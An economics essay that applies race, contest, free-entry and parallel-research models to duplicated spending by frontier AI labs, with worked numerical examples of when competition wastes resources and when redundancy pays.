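# Duplicated work in frontier AI development: its welfare costs and the case for coordination

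## What several labs do twice, and how to judge whether it is waste

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of other companies, known as frontier labs, develop such models largely for the same customers, and each pays for its own research, experiments and training. The resulting models can be hard to tell apart. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) calculates from user ratings that the top-ranked model of September 2024 had about a 52% chance of beating the runner-up on a given request. The labs' spending has since become very large. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computers and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's data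 note for the research group Epoch AI.

Some of this parallel effort is duplication, in which one lab produces knowledge or capability that another already has or will soon have. Some is redundancy, which is worth its cost because one attempt may fail or turn out worse. The same pair of experiments can be either, depending on how likely the first was to fail and how much the answer is worth. Which is more common affects whether governments should encourage more competition among labs, allow them to slow down together, or merge their work into one project.

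### What a lab pays for

Work on a new model starts with ideas for improvements, such as a change to the network's design, a different mix of training text, or a more efficient way to run the arithmetic. Researchers can't tell which will work without testing them, so they try them on small models, then on larger ones. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 innovations used in two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and estimated how much compute (computing power) went into developing each. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an interview with an Anthropic researcher, describes such experiments as a way to reduce uncertainty before the lab commits to a large run. Denain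 and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that most research compute at the three labs they examined went on experiments, data generation, unreleased models and other work outside the final training runs.

The search for ideas that work leaves the most room for duplication. Labs that keep their results secret must each discover that an idea fails. They probably learn less from each other's failures than from each other's successes, since a competitor can learn something from a released model but nothing from an experiment its rival abandoned. A lab some months behind can still skip part of the search. According to Denain and Wu, it can read publications, hear rumours, train on a leading model's output, study that model's behaviour, or gain confidence from knowing that something is possible.

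Labs also spend money on data. Each gathers and cleans much the same public web pages, which is fairly pure duplication. Other data isn't duplicated because only one lab has it. Google can draw on YouTube, Meta on Facebook and Instagram, and Elon Musk's xAI on the social network X. Korinek and Vipra add that good public text is running short, so labs increasingly train new models on synthetic data, which existing models generate. This shifts spending from data to compute, and rivals that each generate their own data duplicate that spending.

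Labs also build training environments, which are simulated workplaces, coding tasks or puzzles in which a model practises while a program or a second model scores its attempts. According to Epoch AI, when the European Union drafted its AI Act, 90 to 99% of training compute went to pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Labs now also rely heavily on later stages, including this one. A coding environment that one lab builds would mostly work just as well for another.

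All this work prepares for the final training run, which produces the model that customers use. The run costs the same whether the model later answers a thousand questions or a trillion. The finished model is also what economists call a non-rival good, because one person's use leaves no less of it for anyone else. Korinek and Vipra conclude that the ideal price for a trained model is zero, leaving aside how anyone would then pay for the training. By the same reasoning, a second run that produces a near-identical model adds little, since the first model could have been copied at almost no cost.

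Before releasing a model, a lab tests it for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. Labs also do longer-term research on keeping models under control. Anthropic estimated that safety work of all kinds took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Labs could all share testing methods, but each would still need to run the tests on its own models, because a clean result for a rival's model is no evidence about them.

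The last large item is the computers that answer customers' requests, and little of this is duplication. When one lab answers a request, its rivals don't have to, so a single company serving everybody would need roughly as many chips as the several companies need together, less the spare capacity each keeps for busy hours. The computers also aren't tied to a particular lab. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX rents out part of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) reports an estimate from the company's stock-market filing that serving customers took less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. Using a lab's total spending to measure possible waste will therefore overstate it.

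Labs pay salaries at every stage of development. Experienced researchers are scarce, and new labs often have to pay a premium to hire them from the leading ones. The premium itself is a transfer from a company to a researcher, not waste. Society loses whatever the researcher would have discovered elsewhere, and gets nothing in return if the new employer has them rediscover what the old one already knows.

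### Welfare and the costs that fall on others

Economists define welfare as total benefit minus total cost for everyone affected, including the labs' owners and staff, their customers, and members of the public who don't use the models. The social optimum is the choice that maximizes welfare. Payments between people cancel out, but chips, electricity and skilled labor count as costs because they could have been used to produce something else. Risks count at their expected cost, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster counts as $1 billion. A government might count only its own citizens' welfare, in which case it would treat customers won from a foreign lab as a gain.

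Labs do not base their decisions on this sum. An externality is a harm or benefit that a decision brings to people who have no part in it, without any payment between them and the decision-maker. A company that considers only its own profit will do too much of what harms outsiders and too little of what helps them.

Research has two externalities that push a firm's spending in opposite directions. Business stealing is the part of a firm's gain that it merely takes from its rivals, and it gives firms a reason to spend more on research than is best for society. A spillover is a benefit that others get from a firm's research without paying for it, such as the head start a published method gives a follower. Because the firm earns nothing from the spillover, it tends to do less of that research than would be best for everyone.

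An example with invented figures shows how business stealing works. Two labs share a market equally, and each can spend $2 billion to release its next model three months sooner. A lab that does this alone takes customers worth $3 billion in profit from the other. If both do it, customers stay with their current lab. Getting the better model sooner is worth $5 billion to customers as a group, beyond what they pay, whichever lab releases it.

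| In $ billion | Lab A | Lab B | Customers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither spends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A spends | +1 | −3 | +5 | +3 |
| Both spend | −2 | −2 | +5 | +1 |

A does better by spending whether B holds back (+1 against 0) or spends (−2 against −3). The same is true for B, so both spend. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party could do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for the parties or for anyone else. Here both labs would prefer that neither had spent, but their customers would not.

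The loss to society is the $2 billion of chips and labour that the second lab uses. The $3 billion that changes hands motivates that spending but is not itself a loss to society.

### Four costs and five benefits

The clearest way parallel work can lower welfare is by making two labs pay for the same discovery. In the example, the second lab's spending adds no benefit for customers.

Spending to take a prize from rivals is a separate cost from duplication, and it can arise even when no two labs discover the same thing. In 2024, Google DeepMind took the top place in a public ranking, and OpenAI released an updated model within a week and regained it. Any effort that goes into the timing of such a release, rather than into the model, only shifts customers between labs. Korinek and Vipra see a precedent in the online platforms of the early 2000s. Many firms entered and bore years of losses,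 each hoping that the market would tip in its favor and give it monopoly profits, but only one or a few survived. The eventual profits were largely a transfer from customers, and much of what the losing firms had spent could not be recovered.

Labs can also build models too early. Chips get cheaper and training methods more efficient every year, so a lab that waits can build the same model for less, but a lab that fears falling behind cannot wait. Rushing also leaves less time for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which shifting compute from capability research to safety research delays each new capability. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers get better services later.

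The remaining problem is that labs impose risk on others. A lab that gets ahead keeps much of the reward, while a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside it. Korinek and Vipra warn that competition may lead developers to cut corners on safety research. Moving too fast and endangering others often go together, but either can happen alone. A lab can develop a harmless product too early, when waiting a year would have halved its cost, and a careless lab can endanger everyone even if it has no rivals.

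Duplication also has several benefits, and the first is insurance against failure. The example assumed that every attempt succeeds, which removes the best reason for having two. In practice, training runs go wrong and promising methods lead nowhere. When that happens to one lab, another is already working on the same problem.

A second lab may also have different ideas. Epoch AI describes how companies with far less compute than the leaders try to use it more efficiently, and how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute. Having less compute seems to have led DeepSeek to questions that a richer lab had less reason to study. Two labs that have the same budget, read the same published literature and hire each other's staff might differ much less, so the second would add less.

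Rivalry tends to make the first success come sooner, which is a benefit if the model is safe and useful enough to justify the downsides of haste, and a harm otherwise. Much disagreement about AI races is about whether earlier arrival is a benefit or a harm.

Competition lowers prices, too. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of output by 92% in less than 18 months from March 2023, and that many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. Better technology must explain part of that fall. A price cut is also partly a transfer from seller to buyer, and welfare rises mainly because people who would not have paid the old price now use the model. Prices so close to the cost of serving customers leave little money for research, which is one reason to doubt they can last.

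The last benefit is that no single organisation holds all the power. Korinek and Vipra argue that if one company controlled systems able to do any mental work a person can do, its power would reach well beyond the economy into social and political life. This benefit is the hardest to put in dollars, and a welfare estimate that leaves it out will be biased towards concentration.

### Wasteful compared with what

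Calling spending wasteful implies that some alternative would have been better, so the judgment can depend on which alternative we compare it with. Five alternatives matter for the evidence on AI labs.

An ideal planner knows everything the labs know, cares about everyone's welfare, and decides how many teams work on each problem, which approaches they take and how fast they go. In the example, the planner would send one lab and reach +3, so by this standard the race wastes $2 billion. No such planner exists, so this gap measures how far the market falls short of the best conceivable result but does not show whether any available policy would do better.

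A monopolist, meaning one profit-seeking company in control of the frontier, would have no rival whose work it could duplicate or whose customers it could take. It would spend the $2 billion only if it could charge customers at least that much for getting the model sooner. Otherwise it would not spend the money, and the total would be 0, which is worse than the wasteful race. A monopoly might also arise without anyone choosing it. Korinek and Vipra point out that rising training costs reduce the number of labs that a market of a given size can support, although the market is also growing.

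A joint project, meaning one organisation that develops frontier models in place of several competing ones, would have no rivals, like a monopoly, but its founders could give it aims other than profit. It could pay once for work that several labs would otherwise each pay for, and pass the benefit on. However, it would concentrate a great deal of power, and independent attempts would be lost unless it kept separate teams.

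Under a common rule, labs stay separate, with their own staff, research and customers, but accept one limit that binds them all. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, work out what such a limit might cover. It would include compute that companies use to improve capabilities, but not many kinds of safety work or outside access to models. In the example, a rule against the three-month rush would bring the total to 0. That is worse than the race if customers gain $5 billion from the earlier model, but much better if they gain only $0.5 billion, because the race would then leave everyone together $3.5 billion worse off. Even at the $5 billion figure, the rule would be better if the rush added more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. Such a rule does little to reduce duplication, since labs may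 still make the same discoveries separately, only more slowly.

Publishing all results would directly reduce duplication without otherwise restricting the labs. It would also weaken the motive to do the research, because a lab gains no customers from an improvement that its rival can copy at once. In the example, both labs would then wait for the other, and the total would again be 0 unless the work was publicly funded or rewarded in some other way. Korinek and Vipra write that before the release of ChatGPT, most AI labs shared findings fairly freely about which model designs worked well, but fierce competition then ended the practice. They suggest that governments could revive such disclosures by requiring them, though they caution that openness about highly capable models may carry its own dangers.

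## Race and contest theory: when rivals spend too much

In the example of the three-month rush, both labs knew exactly what their money would buy, but research is rarely that predictable. In the late 1970s economists began to model it as an R&D race, in which the first rival to succeed, partly by luck, gets most of the reward. In most of these models the rivals spend more on research than would be best for them jointly. Whether they also spend more than is best for society depends largely on how much of a discovery's value the winner can keep.

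### A race in which luck decides the winner

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled identical firms competing to make the same invention. Each firm makes one payment, x, at the start, which buys it a constant success rate, h. A firm with a rate of 0.25 a year would take four years on average to succeed if it worked alone. The first firm to succeed wins a prize worth V, and the others get nothing.

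Let a stand for the combined success rate of the firm's rivals, and r for the discount rate, the percentage by which a reward loses value for each year of waiting. The firm's expected profit is then

V × h / (a + h + r) − x

Without r, the fraction would be the firm's share of total research speed, which is its chance of coming first. Including r discounts the prize for the time the firm must wait to receive it.

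If a firm speeds up slightly, the expected value of its own prize rises at the rate V(a + r) / (a + h + r)², where V is the value of the prize, h is the firm's success rate, a is its rivals' combined success rate, and r is the discount rate. The expected prize of all the firms together rises at only Vr / (a + h + r)². The firm's private gain is therefore (a + r) / r times the joint gain. With four labs that each succeed at a rate of 0.25, and a discount rate of 5%, the ratio is 0.80 to 0.05, or 16. Only a sixteenth of a lab's gain from speeding up comes from making the discovery sooner, and the rest comes from reducing its rivals' chances of winning.

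Loury concluded that, for any given number of firms, each invests more than is socially optimal, and that too many firms enter. If research is inefficient below some minimum scale, firms keep entering until expected profit reaches zero, and by then each is too small to use its research capacity fully. Both conclusions assume that the invention is worth no more to society than to the winner.

### Why four labs enter when one would do

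In a simplified version of the race, each lab's speed is fixed and the lab decides only whether to enter. The prize is $100 billion, entry costs $20 billion, each lab succeeds at a rate of 0.25 a year, and the discount rate is 5%. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic follows the formula above. The last two columns show welfare if the discovery is worth far more to society than the $100 billion the winner receives.

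| Labs | Average wait (years) | Profit per lab ($bn) | Welfare if worth 100 | Welfare if worth 2,000 | Welfare if worth 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 63.3 | 63 | 1,647 | 3,313 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 25.5 | 51 | 1,778 | 3,596 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 11.3 | 34 | 1,815 | 3,690 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 15 | 1,825 | 3,730 |
| 5 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −4 | 1,823 | 3,746 |
| 6 | 0.7 | −3.9 | −23 | 1,815 | 3,751 |
| 7 | 0.6 | −6.1 | −43 | 1,804 | 3,749 |

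Four labs enter, because the fourth still expects a small profit and a fifth would expect a loss. If the discovery is worth only the prize to society, welfare would be highest with one lab, and the race reduces it from about $63 billion to about $15 billion. The fourth lab expects to collect $23.8 billion in prize money, but $22.3 billion of that comes from its rivals' expected winnings. Its entry adds only about $1.5 billion to the labs' combined expected prize, because three others were already looking and a fourth brings the discovery forward by only four months on average.

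The winner seldom captures the full value of a discovery. Customers keep part of the benefit, spillovers help rivals, and other people's later inventions may build on the discovery. If the discovery's total value is 20 times the prize, four labs is the right number. If it is 40 times the prize, six would be better, but the market would still supply only four, because labs respond to the prize and not to the value that goes to others.

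Four labs are the best number only if the discovery is worth between about 13 and 22 times the prize to society. The multiple has to be that large because the fourth lab contributes so little. If the discovery might cause great harm, its expected social value could be less than the prize, and if it were below $24 billion, even one lab would be too many.

Having too few labs can cost more than having too many. Four labs instead of one would waste $48 billion if the discovery is worth $100 billion, while one lab instead of four would lose $178 billion if it is worth $2 trillion. A government that knew the discovery was safe but was unsure of its value would therefore have some reason to tolerate extra labs.

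The result also depends on the discount rate. Frontier models go out of date quickly, so a prize may shrink by much more than 5% for every year a lab is late. At a rate of 30%, three labs enter when one would still be best, but the loss falls to $14 billion. If labs followed similar research paths, the loss would be larger, because their attempts would tend to fail together and an extra lab would add even less than it does in the table.

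### When costs continue until someone wins

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption. In their race a firm still pays a fixed sum, F, to enter, but then spends x every year until somebody succeeds. Its expected profit becomes

(V × h − x) / (a + h + r) − F

In Loury's model, firms pay all their costs up front, and each spends less as the number of rivals grows, although the first success still comes sooner. If costs continue during the race, each firm spends more as the number of rivals grows, which reverses Loury's result on spending per firm.

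The reason is that a lab still in the race can expect some profit from continuing. Winning today earns the prize, V, but gives up that expected profit, so winning is worth V minus the expected profit. Another rival lowers the expected profit from continuing, which makes winning now more attractive. A rival's success also ends the lab's spending, which limits what it can lose by spending heavily. In Loury's version, the lab has already paid, and an extra rival only makes each dollar less likely to earn anything.

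Suppose the prize is still 100, the discount rate is still 5%, and a lab's success rate is a tenth of the square root of its spending. With up-front payment, moving from two labs to four cuts each lab's spending from about 12 to about 9 but raises the total from about 25 to about 36. With running costs, the same change raises each lab's spending from about 12 to about 19 a year. If the discovery were worth no more than the prize, a planner who had to use all four labs would have each spend only about 1 under either arrangement. Loury's main conclusion therefore still holds after Lee and Wilde's change. Under both arrangements, a lab that wins ends its rivals' chance of winning, and it ignores that loss when choosing how much to spend.

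Frontier labs have both kinds of cost. A lab that has signed a long contract for data-centre capacity must pay even if a rival succeeds first, but it can move researchers and short-term rented chips to another problem. However, a lab that loses a race seldom stops spending on the capability, because it still wants to offer its customers something similar, so its costs are harder to escape than Lee and Wilde assumed.

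### Head starts and leapfrogging

In both models, a firm's past research has no effect on its current chance of success, so no firm can be ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, argued that such a contest is not really a race, and studied contests in which experience improves a firm's chance of success.

In their simplest model, a firm's chance of success rises with the time it has spent on research, and the prize is large enough to support one firm but not two that both continue until the end. A head start of any length, even a day, is then enough to keep the other firm out. Both firms know that the leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. After that the leader would never quit, so the follower would eventually have to, and it does better not to start. Economists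 call this pre-emption. It eliminates duplicated spending but leaves a single supplier.

Pre-emption fails when the follower can leapfrog, meaning overtake the leader in knowledge and become the favourite. A chance of winning through luck is not enough to prevent pre-emption. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways leapfrogging could happen. Research may have stages, so a less experienced firm can make a preliminary breakthrough first. Alternatively, firms may learn about each other's efforts only after a delay, so a follower can catch up before the leader can respond.

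The model with delays shows how much a close race can waste. In each period a firm can advance one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost. Suppose one step costs 5, two steps in the same period cost 20, and the prize is 100. A firm working alone with four steps to go would take them one at a time, pay 20 and keep 80. Two firms that are level, each with four steps to go, would both take two steps at a time and finish in two periods. Each would pay 40 for an even chance of winning 100, so together they would keep 20. If one firm falls two or more steps behind, it drops out, and the leader slows to one step at a time.

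When firms are level, a larger prize makes them race hard over a longer stretch. Fudenberg and colleagues found that this lowers welfare in their model unless the benefit of an earlier discovery covers the added cost. If firms could see each other's efforts immediately, however, a firm that fell even slightly behind would give up. Greater openness about research programmes might therefore reduce duplication partly by driving weaker labs out.

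*Preemption Games with Private Information* suggests that when firms keep their progress secret, the costs of duplication are likely to arise early in a race. Frontier AI labs that are some months behind have generally stayed in the race. That fits the theory if they can realistically hope to take the lead, or if coming second is also profitable.

### Arriving too early

Haste can waste money even when firms don't duplicate each other's work. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in research can raise innovation beyond the social optimum, and that firms may choose research that is too fast and takes too few risks. *The Timing of Innovation*, Reinganum's (1989) survey of race models, includes one by Dasgupta and Stiglitz that works much like an auction, in which firms bid by committing to a date of invention.

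Suppose a discovery is worth 100 to the lab that makes it, and the cost of making it is 100 today and halves every year. A lab with no rivals would wait four years and pay 6.25, for a profit worth about 77 today at a 5% annual discount rate. If another lab could take the whole prize by acting slightly earlier, each lab would move its date forward to beat the other, until the winner went ahead today and earned nothing. Only one lab would pay for the discovery, so no work would be duplicated, but the race would have eliminated the entire profit of 77.

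If customers and others receive benefits beyond the prize, society would not want to wait as long. In this example, though, the discovery would have to be worth 1,100 in total, or 11 times the prize, for making it today to be as good as waiting one year.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz also found that an established monopolist may pay to pre-empt potential competitors, since it often has more at stake than they do. If it earns 100 alone and each of two competitors would earn 30, a newcomer would pay at most 30 for the invention that lets it in, while the monopolist would pay up to 70 to keep it out. The monopolist can therefore keep its lead even when the newcomer is just as good at research.

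### Contests for a fixed prize

In a race, spending at least makes the discovery arrive sooner. Some spending, such as effort that goes only into timing a release, has no such benefit. In a contest, every entrant bears its costs whether or not it wins, and spending more raises its chance of the prize. In the standard model, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each entrant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

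With a prize of 120, a lab that spends x against rivals who together spend X expects

120 × x / (x + X) − x

A lab raises its spending, x, until another dollar adds only a dollar of expected prize. This happens when 120 × X / (x + X)² equals 1, where X is its rivals' total spending. With n equal labs, X is (n − 1) times x, so each lab spends 120 × (n − 1) / n², and together they spend (n − 1) / n of the prize. For a prize of 120, two labs spend 60 in total, three spend 80 and four spend 90.

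Most of the waste therefore comes from the first rival. Going from one lab to two adds 60 to total spending, whereas going from three to four adds only 10. Merging two of four equal labs would save little if the remaining three still competed as equals.

Loury's race becomes this contest if the discount rate is zero and each lab's success rate is proportional to its spending. No one then gains from an earlier discovery, so extra spending changes only the labs' chances of winning.

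In a Tullock contest, a lab that spends less than its rival can still win by luck. Luck matters less if a lab's chance of winning is its spending squared, divided by the sum of both labs' squared spending. Two equal labs would then spend 120 between them, the full value of the prize. In the limiting case, the all-pay auction, the highest spender always wins and every lab pays. No fixed amount is safe, because a rival that knew the amount could spend slightly more and win. Each of two labs instead picks an amount at random between 0 and 120, with every amount equally likely. A lab that spends 30 wins a quarter of the time, so its expected winnings are also 30. Expected winnings equal spending for any other amount up to 120, so neither lab can do better by changing its plan. Together they spend 120 on average, but more than that half the time.

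Reinganum's survey distinguishes models in which a firm's spending fixes the exact date of invention from models in which spending only makes an early date more likely. Frontier research probably lies in between. More compute makes success more likely but does not guarantee it.

Two features of the AI market reduce the waste. First, labs that come second still earn money, so labs compete only for the extra amount that first place brings. If the winner gets 120 and the loser 60, two labs in a Tullock contest spend a total of 30, compared with 60 if the loser got nothing. Second, some of the spending also improves the models, and the benefit to customers offsets part or all of its cost.

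### Entry into a crowded market

Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, showed that a market can attract too many firms even without a race. In their basic model, each firm pays a set-up cost and then sells the same product as the others. They asked how many firms a planner would allow if it could control entry but not the firms' later behaviour.

When another firm enters, welfare rises by its profit but falls by the gap between the price and the cost of producing one more unit, multiplied by the number of units that existing firms no longer sell. Because the newcomer considers only its own profit, too many firms will tend to enter if existing firms lose sales and the price is above that production cost.

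Mankiw and Whinston worked through a market with linear demand in which firms choose how much to produce. Seven firms enter where three would be best, thirteen where five would be best, and twenty-six where eight would be best. The losses are small relative to the excess entry, at 7.8%, 5.2% and 3.8%, respectively, of the largest benefit the market could provide before set-up costs.

If that largest benefit is set at 100, each firm's set-up cost is a little over 3. Going from the optimal three firms to seven adds less than 5 in benefits and 12.5 in set-up costs, so welfare falls from about 84 to about 77. However, the added competition lowers the price, so customers gain about 20, while the firms' combined profit falls from about 28 to zero. A government that counted only customers' interests would therefore prefer seven firms to three.

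The loss can be much greater if competition does not lower prices. When firms act as a cartel and keep the monopoly price, each new firm adds a set-up cost without benefiting customers. Firms keep entering until set-up costs use up the monopoly profit. Mankiw and Whinston calculate that this can destroy half of the potential benefit.

The argument is weaker when customers value variety, because a firm with a distinct product creates benefits that it can't fully charge for. In some versions of the model, this effect always outweighs business stealing, and too few firms enter. Even with identical products, a market can end up one firm short, since a single firm may be unable to charge enough to cover its costs. This shortfall can eliminate up to a quarter of the potential benefit.

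Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, extended the excess-entry result to some industries where larger firms produce more cheaply. They also showed that too few firms enter if competition makes existing firms expand their output instead of reducing it. Vives and Vravosinos (2024) found that entry can also fall below the best level when the same investors own shares in competing firms, because newcomers have less reason to take sales from companies their owners also hold.

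The basic model fits AI best when labs offer interchangeable chatbots at prices well above the cost of answering a request. It fits less well when a lab offers a distinct product, or when prices are close to that cost. When prices are that low, taking a customer from a rival does little harm to welfare.

### When research is excessive, insufficient or premature

As a rough test, the race formula implies that each of n equal labs with up-front costs spends too much if the discovery's social value is less than 1 + (n − 1)h / r times the prize. This threshold is 16 for the four labs in the entry example and 6 for two such labs. At a discount rate of 30%, the threshold for four labs falls to 3.5. Overspending is therefore most likely when several strong labs are evenly matched, the winner keeps most of the discovery's value, and a short delay does society little harm.

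Fast copying can leave too few labs in a race that would otherwise have too many. Suppose it cuts the winner's prize from 100 to 50, so that only two labs enter instead of four. If the discovery is still worth 2,000 to society, that is two labs too few. Those two labs may still do much of the same work, so duplication does not prove that total research spending is too high.

Whether rivals spend too much also depends on what happens when two labs succeed at about the same time. In Loury's race, the winner keeps the whole prize even if a rival finishes a day later. *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, by Sah and Stiglitz, describes a market where the total amount of research doesn't depend on the number of firms and is less than society would want. That result makes sense if firms can run several projects at once and if two firms that both succeed compete the price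 down to cost. Another project then earns money only when all the others fail, whoever owns them, so it takes no profit from a rival, but its owner still doesn't capture the benefits that go to customers. Frontier labs that match each other within months and then cut prices look more like this case than like Loury's race.

Weak profits in the existing market can also reduce research. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that competition among sellers of current products lowers innovation compared with monopoly, even though competition in research raises it. More rivals could therefore raise or lower labs' spending, depending on whether they mainly increase the pressure to be first or reduce the value of being first.

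Research comes too early when its cost is falling quickly, a rival could take the reward at any moment, and the public gains little from getting the results slightly sooner. This can happen even if total research spending is too low, because labs compete hardest on results that win customers. A lab may rush to release a better coding model while neglecting research whose benefits would go mostly to its competitors, such as a method for testing whether models are safe.

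## The theory of parallel research: when a second attempt is worth its cost

Before economists modelled research as a race, some studied how a single buyer should proceed when nobody knows which design will work. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) argues that it may be most efficient to run several projects side by side in the early, cheap stages of a programme and drop the weaker ones as test results arrive. Nelson wrote it for RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through an example from Nelson's 1961 article on the same idea.

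The air force needs a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The design has a 40% chance of testing well, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance of testing poorly, in which case it needs another $100 million and 50 months. Only one design goes on to full development. The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month of waiting.

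| Prototypes | Expected cost ($m) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one. The second costs $10 million but raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%, which saves $12 million on average in later development. Scherer objects that Nelson left out the plan in the last row, where the air force builds another prototype only if the previous one disappoints. That plan costs the least but takes the longest, so it is best only if a month of delay costs less than about $0.5 million.

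Parallel work saves money in this example because the expensive stage happens only once. If two rival companies each built a prototype and then finished their own fighter regardless of what the other had found, they would spend $180 million on average instead of $88 million. Frontier labs are closer to this second case, since each develops its own best design into a finished model. Nelson's example is therefore a better argument for several teams working for one buyer than for several companies that each complete a product.

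### The value of a second attempt

Suppose two attempts at the same discovery each succeed with probability p, and the discovery is worth V. Let r now be the correlation between the research paths rather than the discount rate. If r is 0, the attempts succeed or fail independently, and if r is 1, they always succeed or fail together.

Both attempts succeed with probability p² + r × p(1 − p), as follows from a table of outcomes in Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*. The second attempt matters only if it succeeds and the first fails. The chance of that is p minus the chance that both succeed, so the second attempt adds

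p(1 − p)(1 − r)V

where p is each attempt's chance of success, r is the correlation between them and V is the value of the discovery.

If p is 0.5 and V is 100, an independent second attempt adds 25. At a cost of 20, it produces a net gain of 5. If the correlation is 0.5, it adds only 12.5, for a net loss of 7.5. What the second lab earns differs from the value it adds. The last column of the next table shows the lab's expected earnings if a sole winner receives the full 100 and two successful labs share it equally.

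| Correlation | Value added by second attempt | Net gain to society | Second lab's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | −7.5 | 11.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −20 | 5 |

The second lab would enter in every row, even if its work only repeated the first lab's, because it would take half the prize from the first lab whenever both succeeded. In Sah and Stiglitz's market, competition between two successful labs drives the price down to cost. The second lab's expected revenue would then equal the value it adds, so it would stay out if the correlation were above 0.2.

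A difficult problem can justify many attempts if the prize is large. Suppose each independent attempt costs 20 and has a 10% chance of yielding a discovery worth 1,000. The first attempt adds an expected value of 100 and the second adds 90. Later attempts add less, but running 16 at once is still worth the cost. If each attempt instead has a 90% chance of success, the second adds only a tenth as much as the first.

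The correlation can also be negative. Dasgupta and Maskin mention basic research in which only one approach is right but nobody knows which. If there are two approaches, equally likely to be right, and V is 100, trying the second adds 50 to the expected value, as much as trying the first.

The formula treats every attempt as a success or a failure, but two labs usually produce models of different quality. If a model's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, one attempt yields 50 on average and the better of two independent attempts yields about 67, so the second attempt adds about 17 even though neither fails. This gain also shrinks as the attempts become more correlated. Measured similarity between finished AI models is only indirect evidence of that correlation, because it leaves out failed attempts.

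### Whether competitors choose different paths

Labs can partly choose how closely their research resembles a rival's. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, studied competitors in a winner-take-all contest who choose the riskiness or correlation of their research once and simultaneously. They found that neither the firms nor society preferred correlation for its own sake. A firm that succeeds wants its rival to fail, so the firm has an incentive to take a different path if that path is just as good and costs no more.

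Dasgupta and Maskin assumed instead that unusual paths cost more or are less likely to succeed, and concluded that competitors choose projects that are too similar. In the example above, suppose one lab could reduce the correlation between the two labs' attempts from 0.5 to 0 by spending an extra 10. The chance that at least one succeeds would rise by 12.5 percentage points, which is worth 12.5 to society. That lab would gain only 6.25, because its rival would also be the sole winner more often. It would therefore stay on the familiar path, even though the benefit to society of switching would exceed the extra cost.

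This bias disappears if labs that succeed together earn nothing, since the lab that switched would then gain the full 12.5. Dasgupta and Maskin also caution that simultaneous discoveries do not by themselves show that researchers' projects are too similar, because some would occur even if every team chose the path best for society.

Their results on risk suggest that competition can push labs towards riskier research. Suppose a lab can choose a project worth anything from $40 billion to $50 billion, or one worth anything from $30 billion to $60 billion, with every value in each range equally likely. Its rival has the narrower project, and the lab with the better result receives its full value while the other receives nothing. Choosing the wider project raises the first lab's expected revenue by $2.8 billion, but it raises the expected value of the better result by only $2.2 billion. The rest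 is revenue taken from the rival, so a lab might pay more for the riskier project than the improvement is worth. This doesn't always hold, because Bhattacharya and Mookherjee found that the gap between the risk labs choose and the risk that is best for society depends on how lopsided the distribution of results is.

In *The road not taken*, Letina (2016) modelled firms that can each pursue any number of approaches to an innovation. Exactly one approach will work, all look equally promising, and they differ only in cost. Every firm that tried the right approach gets the innovation. In equilibrium, many firms try the cheapest approaches, fewer try the more expensive ones, and some approaches may go untried.

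Suppose there are 100 approaches and three firms. The innovation earns $100 billion if only one firm has it, $30 billion each if two do, and $10 billion each if all three do. Since each approach has a 1% chance of being right, all three firms try any approach that costs less than $100 million. Two try those costing between $100 million and $300 million, and one tries those costing between $300 million and $1 billion. If the innovation is worth $150 billion to society, approaches costing between $1 billion and $1.5 billion are also worth trying, but no firm tries them.

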